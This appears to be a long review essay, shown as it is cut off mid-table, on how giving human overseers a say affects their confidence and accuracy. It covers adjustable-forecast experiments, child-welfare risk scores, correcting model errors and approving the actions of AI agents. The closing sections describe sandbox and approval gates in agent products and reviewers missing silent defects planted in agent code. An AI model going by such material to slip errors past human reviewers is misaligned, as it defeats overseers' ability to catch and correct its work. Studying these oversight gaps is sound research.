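An overseer who can change an output can act on her doubts without persuading anyone. Researchers first studied this kind of outcome control as a way to get people to use algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts often preferred a human forecaster, even if they had seen the algorithm do better. People lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake. Most participants who had not seen the algorithm perform chose to use it, so algorithm aversion is mainly a reaction to seeing it err.

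A remedy for this aversion need not improve oversight. Making people readier to use an algorithm could also worsen the opposite fault, automation bias.

### Three studies of adjustable forecasts

The same three researchers then tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: People Will Use Imperfect Algorithms If They Can (Even Slightly) Modify Them* (2018). Participants predicted the percentile ranks of real American high-school students on a standardised maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject. A statistical model used the same facts, and the researchers told participants that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

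In the first study, people earned a $5 bonus if their forecasts were off by no more than 5 percentiles on average, and a dollar less for each further 5 percentiles of error. Before making 20 forecasts, most participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts and their own. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use them.

| Study | Permitted changes | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
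|---|---|---|---|
| First (288 people, in a laboratory) | None | 32% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles per forecast | 76% | 4.7 percentiles |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | 5.3 percentiles |
| Second (816 people, online) | None | 47% | – |
| | Up to 10 percentiles per forecast | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |
| | Up to 5 percentiles per forecast | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| | Up to 2 percentiles per forecast | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |

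In both studies, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors and earned more than people who could not. They did better because more of them used the model, which was more accurate than people's own forecasts, not because they were better forecasters.

Permission to adjust forecasts by up to 2 percentiles was close to a placebo. Such a small change can do little to reduce an average error of 17.5 percentiles, and participants knew the limit when they chose whether to use the model. The permission still raised use of the model by 21 percentage points. People apparently wanted some influence over the result and cared little about the amount, just as some dice players wanted to roll the dice without believing that it improved their odds. People also want influence over forecasts made by other people. In a supplementary experiment, permission to adjust by 5 percentiles raised the share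 of people using another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent, and the share using the algorithm's from 46 to 69 per cent.

The third study is more relevant to oversight because no participant could refuse the model at first. Half of the 818 participants had to accept the model's first ten forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. Before learning the results, participants rated their satisfaction with the procedure they had used and their confidence that it had performed well.

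In Dietvorst and colleagues' third study, people who could adjust the model's forecasts were clearly more satisfied than people who had to accept them. They were also slightly more confident, but the difference was not significant for either those who could adjust by up to 10 percentiles (p = .20) or those who could adjust freely (p = .09). People with the 10-percentile limit did about as well as the model, while those who could adjust freely had significantly larger errors than those who had to accept it. Dietvorst and colleagues also found no interesting differences in confidence in their first two studies. Their experiments therefore support the claim that letting people adjust forecasts makes them more satisfied. The third study only weakly suggests that it raises confidence more than accuracy, since people who could adjust freely were less accurate but not significantly more confident.

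After seeing how they had done, participants chose a method for ten more forecasts. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30 per cent chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not been able to. Those who had been able to adjust the model also rated it more highly relative to themselves. According to an earlier draft of the paper, people who had been unable to adjust thought their own forecasts were more accurate than the model's, while people who had adjusted thought the two were about equal. In the second round, people who relied only on themselves were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, and those who relied only on the model were off by 18.2.

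Adjusting the model therefore seems to have given people a more realistic view of it, since it increased their trust, which had been too low. One reason may be that they had tried the task and seen their own results, while the others had only looked at the model's forecasts.

In the draft, people became significantly less satisfied and less confident after learning their results only if they had been unable to adjust the model, even though their forecasts had been slightly more accurate than those of people who could. An overseer who stays confident after poor results will be slow to notice that she is doing badly. However, the published version leaves these ratings out of its main text, and participants gave them after also reading about two alternative methods, which may have affected their answers.

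### Later tests of the effect

Cheng and Chouldechova repeated the test of outcome control on two online platforms in 2023. They only partly confirmed the earlier result and noted problems with reproducibility. They also found that process and outcome control together worked no better than either alone. This fits the idea that a little influence is enough, because two kinds of control should have worked better than one if people wanted as much as they could get.

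Process control may also change how much people adjust the output. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), letting users choose a forecasting model can reduce their later adjustments, and users are often good at avoiding the worst models even when they don't pick the best one. Adjusting less is useful if people mostly make forecasts worse, but it can also leave in place a real error that an overseer would have corrected.

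Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) report a clearer replication in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather and the time. Average demand was 190 bikes, and participants knew that the model was off by about 80 on average. They could earn up to £5 for accuracy.

| What people could do with the model | Share who chose it | Average error in final predictions |
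|---|---|---|
| Accept its predictions or ignore them | 51.1% | 128.3 bikes |
| Adjust its predictions by up to 50 bikes, or ignore them | 73.9% | 109.5 bikes |
| See its predictions and use them freely | No choice required | 100.0 bikes |

The right to adjust again increased use of the model and reduced errors. If everyone had accepted the model's predictions, the average error would have been about 80 bikes. People who used the model freely did much better than people who could refuse it, but their average error was still about 20 bikes higher than the model's.

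Sixty-eight participants beat the model, and all but one had access to its predictions. Bohlen and colleagues take this as a sign that people can spot and correct the model's shortcomings. But some people would beat the model by luck over only 20 predictions, so the count alone can't show that participants had found its errors.

Half the participants also saw charts showing how each factor affected the model's predictions. The charts did not significantly change how many people used the model or how accurate they were. The researchers calculate that detecting an effect on accuracy as small as the one they observed would have required about 1,300 people, so the charts may have helped a little. Comparing the charts with the right to adjust is still informative, because that right had a large effect in the same sample.

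### When greater use improves accuracy

In these experiments, allowing people to adjust a model's output led more of them to use the model, which was more accurate than they were, but it also let them make the output worse. The net effect on accuracy depends on how many people would have used the model without being allowed to adjust it.

In an invented example, an algorithm is right 80 per cent of the time, people working alone 65 per cent, and people who adjust the algorithm's answers 76 per cent. In each of two organisations, 73 per cent of staff use the algorithm if they can adjust it.

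| | Use without a say | Accuracy without a say | Use with a say | Accuracy with a say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant staff | 50% | 72.5% | 73% | 73.0% |
| Willing staff | 66% | 74.9% | 73% | 73.0% |

Without a say, half of the reluctant staff are right 80 per cent of the time and half are right 65 per cent of the time, which averages 72.5 per cent. With a say, 73 per cent of them are right 76 per cent of the time and the rest are right 65 per cent of the time, which averages 73.0 per cent. The general formula for the change is:

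change in accuracy = (rise in use × 15 points) − (use with a say × 4 points)

A person gains the 15 points by switching from their own judgement to the unadjusted algorithm, and users lose the 4 points by adjusting it. For the reluctant staff, the gain is 3.45 points and the loss is 2.92, so accuracy rises by about half a point. For the willing staff, the gain is only 1.05 points and the loss is the same, so accuracy falls by nearly 2 points. Giving staff a say leaves accuracy unchanged if about 53.5 per cent of them would have used the algorithm without one.

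This calculation assumes that people who use the algorithm only when they can adjust it are as good at the task as everyone else. If they adjust more heavily than the others, giving them a say will help less than the formula suggests. This may have happened in an experiment in the earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which 1,040 people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. Letting people change ten of the model's 20 forecasts as much as they liked raised its use from 47 to 77 per cent, but accuracy did not improve. Some of those who used the model made large changes that made its forecasts less accurate, and those who still refused it forecast especially badly.

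Many overseers can't choose whether to use an algorithm. An employer who has already installed a system usually expects staff to review its output, and a moderator can't decline to have a filter. In these cases, permission to adjust the output brings no gain from greater use. Its only effect comes from the adjustments themselves, which lose 4 points in the invented example.

Even this figure does not measure how many errors people catch. If the algorithm gets 20 out of 100 answers wrong, one group of reviewers might correct 2 of them and spoil 6 right answers, while another corrects 12 and spoils 16. Both groups end up with 76 right answers, but the first has corrected 10 per cent of the algorithm's errors and the second 60 per cent. The second group might be worth having if the original errors are dangerous and the new ones are merely inconvenient.

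### Interventions in the wrong places

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) was designed so that choosing the algorithm more often would not itself improve accuracy. Its 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted the same American maths results with help from either an algorithm or another person, whichever they chose. They knew that both sources were equally accurate. One group had to submit the chosen source's estimate unchanged, and the other could adjust it without limit.

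| | Could not adjust | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the algorithm over the person | 66% | 73% |
| Confidence in their own estimates (0 to 100) | 41 | 48 |
| Average error in percentiles | 17.4 | 18.0 |

Since the two sources were equally good, choosing the algorithm more often could not improve anyone's accuracy. The adjustments added a small error of 0.6 percentiles, so accuracy fell while confidence rose by 7 points.

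This is the most direct support for the inflation claim among the experiments on adjustable forecasts. Confidence and accuracy are on different scales, so only the direction of the inflation is clear. People who had to submit someone else's figure may have understood the question about confidence in their estimates differently, because they had made no estimates of their own. The researchers also asked the question only once, at the end, and participants never learned how accurate they had been.

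Participants changed 63 per cent of the estimates, so they were not simply approving them all. But they did not intervene more when the errors were large. Sele and Chugunova classed the worst quarter of the estimates, those at least 26 percentiles off, as large errors. Participants changed 60 per cent of these and 64 per cent of the others. When they changed an estimate, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles if the error was large and by 11.3 if it was smaller.

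If a change counts as a flag and only large errors count as errors, the hit rate is 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate 64 per cent. That gives a d′ of about −0.1, slightly worse than flagging at random. A likely reason is that participants had the same facts as the algorithm. When a student does far better than her profile suggests, the algorithm makes a large error, but participants could not have predicted this from the profile either, so being allowed to intervene was of little use to them.

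The experiment shows that people can feel surer of their work even when they can barely tell what needs correcting. It can't show that the right to adjust made people worse at detecting errors, because the other group had no opportunity to flag any. On average, participants rated their support for always keeping a human in the loop at 75 out of 100.

Lie detection is a harder test still, because people are poor at it and don't realise this. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2021) built a model that could tell true from false statements 69 per cent of the time. According to *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), accuracy in that study fell to chance when people could overrule the model, and also when they could only adjust its judgments within set limits. Limits protected accuracy in the maths forecasts, but they may work less well when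 the answer is yes or no, since a small adjustment can change "lie" to "truth".

Loconte and colleagues, including Kleinberg and Verschuere, then studied which judgments people reject. They showed 373 people statements about events such as operations and car accidents, along with a fictitious model's verdicts on whether each statement was truthful. The model was right 89 per cent of the time for some participants and 54 per cent for others. People followed the more accurate model more closely. But they departed further from a verdict the more confident the model was, especially when it judged a statement to be a lie. Their changes either worsened the model's performance or left it unchanged.

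The researchers had paired confidence levels with statements at random, so high-confidence verdicts were no more likely to be right than low-confidence ones. Rejecting high-confidence verdicts was therefore no worse than rejecting others. But rejecting any verdict from the 89 per cent model was usually a mistake. Participants overestimated their ability to detect lies, which partly explains the pattern. Loconte and colleagues add that people generally assume others are honest and are reluctant to call anyone a liar. An overseer with these habits will be too ready to override verdicts that someone is lying, whether or not she has had a say before.

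In an experiment by von Schenk and colleagues (2024), summarised by Loconte and colleagues, some participants could choose whether to see a lie-detection algorithm's verdict, while others saw it automatically. Those who chose to see it were more likely than the others to follow an accusation. This doesn't show that choosing made them more compliant, because people who ask for advice may already be more inclined to trust it. But it is a reason not to assume that people who have a say will use it to resist the algorithm.

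### What the child-welfare workers knew

In real use, some overseers have overridden wrong scores far more selectively. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, an algorithm gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records on the family. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home scored 18 or more, workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

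The county later discovered a fault that had fed the algorithm some wrong inputs. Database queries often returned zero when the family had a record, so some scores were too low. Others were too high. The researchers recalculated the correct score for each of 11,802 reports and compared it with the one workers had seen.

After the tool was introduced, workers investigated more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the overall rate stayed at around 45 per cent. But they did not always follow the scores that were wrong. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. Findings from home visits supported these decisions. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15 per cent of the other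 families in that range.

Workers were less good at recognising scores that were too high. They overrode 34 per cent of all the labels that made an investigation mandatory, and 43 per cent of the labels that were wrong. This suggests some ability to tell which labels were wrong, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval, but workers still followed most of the wrong labels.

The workers had information that the algorithm lacked. They had heard the call, which the score did not take into account, and they could see the correct history in the county's records even when the fault had turned it into a zero. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job after the tool is introduced would do as well.

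The system also showed workers only a score, without the inputs behind it. The researchers think a list of inputs might have exposed the fault at once, since a worker would have seen a zero where she knew there was a record. They also think workers might have trusted the list and stopped checking the records themselves.

A worker could correct a wrong score in this way without noticing that it was wrong. She might have heard something alarming on the call and decided to investigate regardless of the score. The result is the same for the child, but a worker who hasn't noticed a fault won't report it, and the next family's score may be wrong too.

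The study was also retrospective, and some recalculated scores differed because the facts of the case had changed, such as who the suspected perpetrator was. In those cases, workers may seem to have corrected an error when they only had newer information. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores less than the fault did. The study is good evidence that people with the right information can correct an algorithm. But it didn't measure workers' confidence or include workers who lacked the power to override, so it doesn't test whether that power raises confidence more than accuracy.

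*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a later field experiment (N = 4,681) with the random assignment that the Allegheny study lacked. It took place in another American child-protection agency, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a child would end up in foster care, but they were free to ignore it. Hospital admissions for injury were 21 per cent lower among children in this group, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

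The teams investigated more of the children who were in danger, but not simply by picking those with high scores. Their notes suggest that, with the score summarising a family's history, they could consider what had changed since. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and better than if they had been required to investigate every high score. The evidence for these two comparisons is weaker than for the fall in injuries. Legal and practical obstacles prevented the researchers from having the algorithm alone decide the cases of one group of families, so they had to calculate what would have happened.

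All the teams in the trial had full discretion, with or without the algorithm. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of giving people with discretion an algorithm, rather than the effect of letting people adjust or override one they already use. It still counts against the view that human discretion must cancel out the benefit of a good algorithm.

How much freedom overseers should have also depends on how much they know that the model does not. In the maths task, people had no such knowledge, so a 10-percentile limit did no measurable harm to accuracy, and it pleased them as much as complete freedom. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that large adjustments can help when forecasters have important information that the model lacks. Their earlier draft cites research by Fildes and colleagues in which supply-chain experts improved forecasts with large adjustments but also made small ones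 that did not help. A tight limit would have blocked only the adjustments that helped. In Allegheny County, workers investigated the highest-risk cases about as often when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct. They could not have done so under a rule that kept their decisions close to the score.

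## Correcting a model's mistakes

Correcting a model's mistakes seems even more likely than adjusting a forecast to make an overseer confident, though some evidence suggests the opposite. It seems more likely because an adjustment changes a single result, while corrective feedback should also improve later ones, and because the overseer has put work into the system and expects it to learn.

### The face detector that never learned

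Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, asked 153 online workers to review what they presented as an AI system that found human faces in photographs. The researchers had drawn the boxes around the faces by hand. Of the 90 photographs, 18 contained an error, either a box around something other than a face or a face without a box.

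All participants said whether each result was right. Some also corrected errors by deleting boxes and drawing new ones, and the researchers told them the system would learn from this between rounds. The others believed their answers would only go to the researchers afterwards.

People who corrected the system's errors thought it was less accurate and trusted it less than people who didn't (p < .01 for both). The reported statistics imply differences of 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected corrections to raise trust if the system improved and lower it if it didn't, much as people resent a group that ignores their input. The system's accuracy rose from 70 to 90 per cent over three rounds for some participants, and fell from 90 to 70 or stayed at 80 for others. People noticed these trends, but correcting errors lowered trust whichever trend they saw.

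The corrections had no effect on the output, so the people who made them had only the appearance of a say. Making corrections lowered their confidence in the system rather than inflating it, even though the system was equally accurate for everyone. It is less clear whether their estimates became less realistic, because the tests compared the two groups' estimates with each other and did not establish which group was closer to the truth.

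### Correction without the promise of learning

People who made corrections in the 2020 study also believed that the system was learning, so either the correcting or the belief could have lowered their trust. The same researchers separated the two in the first experiment of *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, from July 2026. The 107 participants used a face detector that was right 80 per cent of the time in every round. Some only judged the results, while others also redrew the detector's boxes. Within each group, some believed that the system was learning and others did not.

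| Effect of redrawing boxes | 2020 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated accuracy | Lower (p < .01) | Lower, but not significantly (p = .050) |
| Trust | Lower (p < .01) | No significant difference |
| Perceived change over the rounds | No significant difference | More negative (p < .05) |

Hearing that the system was learning made no significant difference to any of these measures, but people may have believed it only weakly. Those who had heard it gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7, where 4 is neutral, to the statement that the system used their feedback correctly.

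The paper's abstract and introduction say that interactive correction lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, and the abstract adds that this happened whether or not the system improved. That describes the 2020 results, but in the new experiment neither effect was significant and the system's accuracy never changed. The paper's summary of the experiment is more careful and gives the perceived change over time as the main finding. That result only just reached significance, and the 2020 experiment had found no such difference.

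The borderline p-value also needs careful interpretation. The reported test statistic, F(1, 103) = 3.71, corresponds to a p-value of about .057, so "not significant" is correct by the usual standard. But the implied difference is about 0.38 standard deviations, close to the 0.44 found in 2020, and with 107 people the study had only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the earlier one.

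The experiment is also not an independent replication, because two of its four groups are from the 2020 study. One of these had only judged the results and did not expect the model to learn, and the other had redrawn boxes and expected it to learn. Each type of feedback therefore has one old group and one new one, so a general difference between the two periods would not bias the comparison between redrawing and judging. But it would look the same as an effect of redrawing that depended on whether people expected the model to learn.

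### History or computer science?

The other two experiments in the paper used text. A simple program labelled textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced its choice. It was right 80 per cent of the time in each of three rounds of 15 passages. One group of participants gave the program no feedback, a second corrected its labels and rated its words, and a third also rewrote the word lists. The second and third groups wrongly believed that the program was learning.

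Trust and estimated accuracy did not differ significantly with the amount of feedback people gave, either among the 144 online workers in the second experiment or among the 94 computing students in the third. The test of the students' trust has a small flaw. Its degrees of freedom imply 104 people, so it seems to include the ten whom the researchers had excluded for inaccurate answers.

Participants in all groups wrongly thought that the program was improving, even those who had given it no feedback and had no reason to expect it to learn. The online workers all saw the passages in the same order, so the later ones may just have seemed easier. When the researchers varied the order for the students, the perceived improvement was smaller but did not disappear. The researchers suggest that people gradually came to accept the program's reasoning. An overseer who corrects a system every day could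 easily credit her corrections with an improvement that she would have imagined anyway.

### Why fixing an error might lower trust

Honeycutt and colleagues propose that fixing an error makes it memorable. A reviewer can pass over a correct photograph quickly, but to fix an error she must stop, delete a box and draw another. When she later estimates the system's accuracy, the errors come to mind more easily than the correct results. All the participants in the 2020 study had to notice the errors, so on this account the effect came from fixing them.

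This explanation is plausible, but neither paper tested what people remembered. The researchers also suggest that people may have trusted the system less because they found making corrections annoying. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could ask some people to redraw boxes that were already right. Their trust should also fall if annoyance is the cause, but not if people lose trust because they remember the system's errors.

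People did similar work without seeing any errors in *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems* (Mahmood, Ajaykumar and Huang, 2021). The 35 participants labeled road photographs to "train" several driving assistants, but never saw the assistants' output. After drawing boxes around everything they considered relevant, they rated one assistant 9 points out of 100 more capable than a ready-trained assistant. They rated a second assistant, for which they had only listed the relevant items, 2 points less capable than the ready-trained one. Drawing boxes therefore doesn't always lower people's opinion of a system, which fits the idea that seeing errors lowers it. But some of the added confidence was reasonable, because precise labels make better training data.

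The 2026 paper gives another explanation for the difference between faces and text. A box around a face is objectively right or wrong, so correcting it feels like repairing a faulty product. Which five words best reveal a passage's topic is partly a matter of opinion, so changing them feels more like teaching the system to think the way the user does. The researchers note that studies with favourable results have mostly let people shape a system to their preferences.

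This contrast may be real, but comparing separate experiments can't establish it. Nobody randomly assigned people to faces or text, and the tasks differed in more than subjectivity. Only the text program gave reasons for its choices. Each passage came with a word list whether its label was right or wrong, so rewriting the lists did not draw attention to errors the way redrawing boxes did. The passages' labels were also as objective as the faces, yet correcting them did not measurably lower trust.

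The researchers also never tested whether the effect was larger for faces than for text, and in the 2026 experiment the effect on faces was uncertain. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control subjectivity directly. They could do so by giving everyone the same passages and editing tool, then asking half the participants to mark the words that appear in a history glossary and the other half to mark the words they find most telling.

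The adjustable forecasts don't fit the contrast well. The paper counts them among the studies in which people applied their preferences, but each student had a real test score, so each forecast was objectively more or less accurate. Participants couldn't see how wrong a forecast was when they adjusted it. Perhaps trust falls when people can see the error, whether or not the task has a single right answer.

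### Feedback with and without explanations

Correcting objective errors can also raise trust. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) ran two experiments, each with 180 people, in which a program labelled emails as being about hockey or baseball. The program was right 76.5 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 94.4 per cent in the second. Some people gave it no feedback, some confirmed or corrected its labels, and some named the three words that should have decided each label. Half of each group also saw an explanation, which listed the three words that had most influenced the program.

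With the weaker program, both kinds of feedback raised trust and reduced frustration. Explanations lowered trust and increased frustration, apparently because they exposed the program's poor reasoning. The worst combination was therefore explanations without a chance to give feedback.

People who named words trusted the weaker program more than people who gave no feedback did, but they also thought it less accurate. These two answers can be consistent, because the trust question was whether they would let the program sort their boss's emails in the future, and people who have just taught a poor program may expect it to improve. The researchers also showed participants an email that the program had mislabelled and asked how it would label that email now.

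| Feedback given to the weaker program | Expected a correct label, no explanation | Expected a correct label, with explanation | Accuracy after learning from the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 43% | 76.5% |
| Confirmed or corrected labels | 80% | 86% | 83.6% |
| Named important words | 90% | 73% | 86.2% |

The program did not learn during the experiment, but when the researchers applied the feedback afterwards, it improved the program's accuracy by 7 to 10 points. People who had given feedback therefore had good reason to expect some improvement. About half of those who had given none also expected the error to disappear. Some of them thought the program would learn from its mistakes by itself.

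With the stronger program, similar feedback improved accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.4 points, but people who named words still expected more improvement than people who gave no feedback. Corrections help less when a system is already good, and an overseer may not lower her expectations to match. People rated their expectations on a scale from "much worse" to "much better", so the ratings don't measure how much they overestimated their influence. Feedback did not generally raise trust in the stronger program. Among people who saw no explanations, those who had to name words trusted it less than those who gave no feedback.

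These results may differ from the face-detector study's partly because of timing. Smith-Renner and colleagues' participants rated the program before they could see whether it had learned, while Honeycutt and colleagues' participants kept seeing new errors after making their corrections. But timing can't fully explain the difference, since making corrections lowered participants' trust in the face detector even when its accuracy was rising.

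### Correcting language models

People may miss most of a language model's errors and still trust it. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had 80 people check a model's answers to four maths problems, two of which it got wrong. Anyone who objected to an answer said what was wrong with a particular step, and the model redid its work from there. One group saw the reasoning as short, linked steps and the other saw it as ordinary text.

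People found the linked steps more useful and easier to work with, but were no better at judging the answers with them. They judged 62 per cent correctly, compared with 68 per cent for people who saw ordinary text. Guessing would have got 50 per cent right. Across both groups, 43 of the 80 people caught neither of the wrong answers, yet average trust was about 6.1 out of 7 in each group. Everyone could make corrections, so the experiment can't show whether that ability raised or lowered trust. It does show that people can have the means to correct a model, miss its errors and still trust it highly.

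In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), users sent corrections to a planning system built on language models, often written like bug reports. Their average trust in language models in general was 3.6 out of 7 before the task, and their average trust in this system was 5.5 during it. The higher rating may only mean that the system was better than they expected. Users checked less in the second half of the session as they hurried to finish, though tiredness could also explain this.

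An overseer's trust in a model may depend on who corrects its mistakes. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) reports an experiment in which 120 people saw a correction to a chatbot's false statement. The correction reduced their belief in the statement equally whether it came from the chatbot itself, a web page or an expert chatbot, but the chatbot kept its credibility only when it corrected itself. Participants did not make the corrections, so applying this result to overseers is speculative. If it does apply, an overseer may keep more trust in a model that fixes its own error after a hint than in one whose output she has to rewrite, even though she caught the same error in both cases.

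### Whether people caught more errors

These studies say much more about what people thought of a system than about how well they reviewed its work.

| Study | Impressions measured | Participants' own error detection |
|---|---|---|
| Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) | Trust, estimated accuracy, perceived change | Recorded, but used only to exclude people |
| *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback* (2026) | The same | Recorded, but used only to exclude people |
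| Mahmood and colleagues | Trust, comfort, expected capability | Not measured, as people saw no output |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues | Trust, frustration, perceived accuracy, expected improvement | Recorded (over 90% of labels right), but not compared between groups |
| Schröppel | Trust, usefulness, ease of use | Compared between groups, but everyone could make corrections |

Trust ratings can't fill this gap. In *PaperTrail* (2026), people edited answers written by a language model. With an ordinary interface, those who trusted the model more changed less of its text (r = 0.57 between trust and reliance). With an interface that showed the evidence for each claim, trust no longer predicted how much they edited.

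Interaction can help people catch more of a model's errors when it helps them follow the reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Nguyen (2025) reports that 125 people caught 73.5 per cent of errors with ordinary written reasoning and between 80.6 and 85.6 per cent with three interactive formats. But the study tested ways of exploring the model's reasoning, not the effect of correcting it.

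Honeycutt and colleagues could have compared hit and false-alarm rates between people who made corrections and people who did not. If distrust had made the correctors more watchful, they would have caught more errors and perhaps raised more false alarms. But the comparison might have revealed little, because the researchers excluded anyone who recognised fewer than 75 per cent of the errors or of the correct results, so everyone in the analysis was good at spotting errors, most of which were obvious.

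In oversight, the memorable-error explanation can apply only to errors a reviewer notices, since she can't fix or remember the others. If the explanation is right, correcting a model will lower confidence most among overseers who catch many of its errors. Those who miss most of them will make few corrections and have little to remind them that the model is unreliable.

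## Planning and approving the work of AI agents

An AI agent can make errors when it plans, acts or reports the result. An overseer can have a say by editing the plan before the agent starts, approving or rejecting individual actions, redirecting the agent while it works, and accepting the result or sending it back.

Products combine these options differently. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several. The coding agent Devin stops for approval of its plan and again for approval of the finished code. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets users approve an action, reject it or change its details first. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and asks for approval only when a command would reach outside it.

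Approving a single step combines outcome control with process control, because it settles one action and shapes the ones that follow.

### Editing the plan or stepping in later

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju divided 248 people into four groups. One group could edit the agent's plan, one could step in while the agent carried it out, one could do both, and one could do neither. People who could step in saw each proposed action and could let it go ahead, comment on it or specify a different one. Everyone did the same six everyday tasks in a simulation. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a far weaker model than those of 2026.

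The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was good. The table shows how often each group ended with a correct result.

| Task | Original plan | No say | Could step in | Could edit the plan | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency transactions | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
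| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set and change an alarm | Good | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book return flights | Good | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages did not differ significantly, but they conceal effects in opposite directions.

In the currency task, the plan put both transactions into one step. The agent turned each main step into a single action, so it left one transaction out. Splitting the step fixed this, but only about one in nine of the people who could edit the plan got a correct result. People who could only intervene later had no way to add the missing action, and none of them succeeded.

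The trip to Japan had the opposite problem. The plan was good, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. Stepping in raised success from 6 to 23 per cent, while editing the plan did not help, because the agent made the mistake afterwards. The office manager's hotel dates went wrong in the same way. In the experiment, a third of the 717 top-rated plans still led to a wrong result, about half the time because the agent filled in a wrong detail.

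The alarm plan needed no changes, so editing could only make it worse. The success rate fell from 95 to 75 per cent among people who could edit the plan but not step in. Editing significantly lowered plan quality in four of the six tasks, including all three that started with a good plan. People deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times, so some of the damage may have come from deleting details the agent needed.

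Giving people a say therefore helped when they had it at the stage where the fault arose and they recognised the fault. Whether it helps on balance depends on how often the agent is wrong. Half the plans in this experiment were flawed. A better agent would produce more sound plans, like the one for the alarm, so editors would have fewer faults to fix and more good plans that they could make worse.

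### Trust stayed the same and confidence fell

Neither kind of involvement significantly changed people's trust in the agent, as measured by questionnaire. The researchers also asked after each plan whether people trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit the plans, 79 to 97 per cent trusted each flawed plan.

The researchers counted this as misplaced trust, but they scored the answers against the quality of the plan, not the outcome. The agent succeeded with the flawed credit card plan 78 per cent of the time without help, but failed with the good plan for Japan 94 per cent of the time. Someone who trusted the first plan and doubted the second would have scored badly on both, despite predicting the usual outcomes.

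The currency task gives cleaner evidence because nobody who could not edit the plan got a correct result. Any of them who trusted the result were therefore mistaken, including 52 per cent of those with no say and 56 per cent of those who could step in. Being able to step in did not visibly help people recognise the failure, but with about 64 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a 13-point improvement in error detection to a 21-point decline.

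Having a say lowered people's confidence. Those who could edit the plan were significantly less confident about the planning, and those who could step in were significantly less confident about the execution. The group with no say was the most confident at both stages. Accuracy did not reliably change, so these results are the opposite of what we would expect if having a say raised confidence more than accuracy.

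One reason may be that taking part was hard work. Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and stepping in increased effort. Another may be that people can doubt the choices they make, while those who only watch have made none to doubt. The experiment didn't test either explanation. But it counts against a simple version of the idea that people overvalue what they helped to make, because the people who worked on the plans were less sure of them.

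### Confident reviews that missed hidden defects

High confidence is still common among people who work closely with agents. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, made an error that caused the supplied checks to fail in two others, and introduced a silent defect, which the checks did not reveal, in the remaining two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

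Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had one and produced usable results. After 34 of the 43 misses (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their average confidence was only slightly higher for code they had fixed (4.30) than for code that was still wrong (4.12). A manager who sent only the low-confidence code to a second reviewer would have let through most of the remaining defects.

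Dissanayake and colleagues separate three things that people might mean by oversight:

| Dimension | What it covers | How the study measured it |
|---|---|---|
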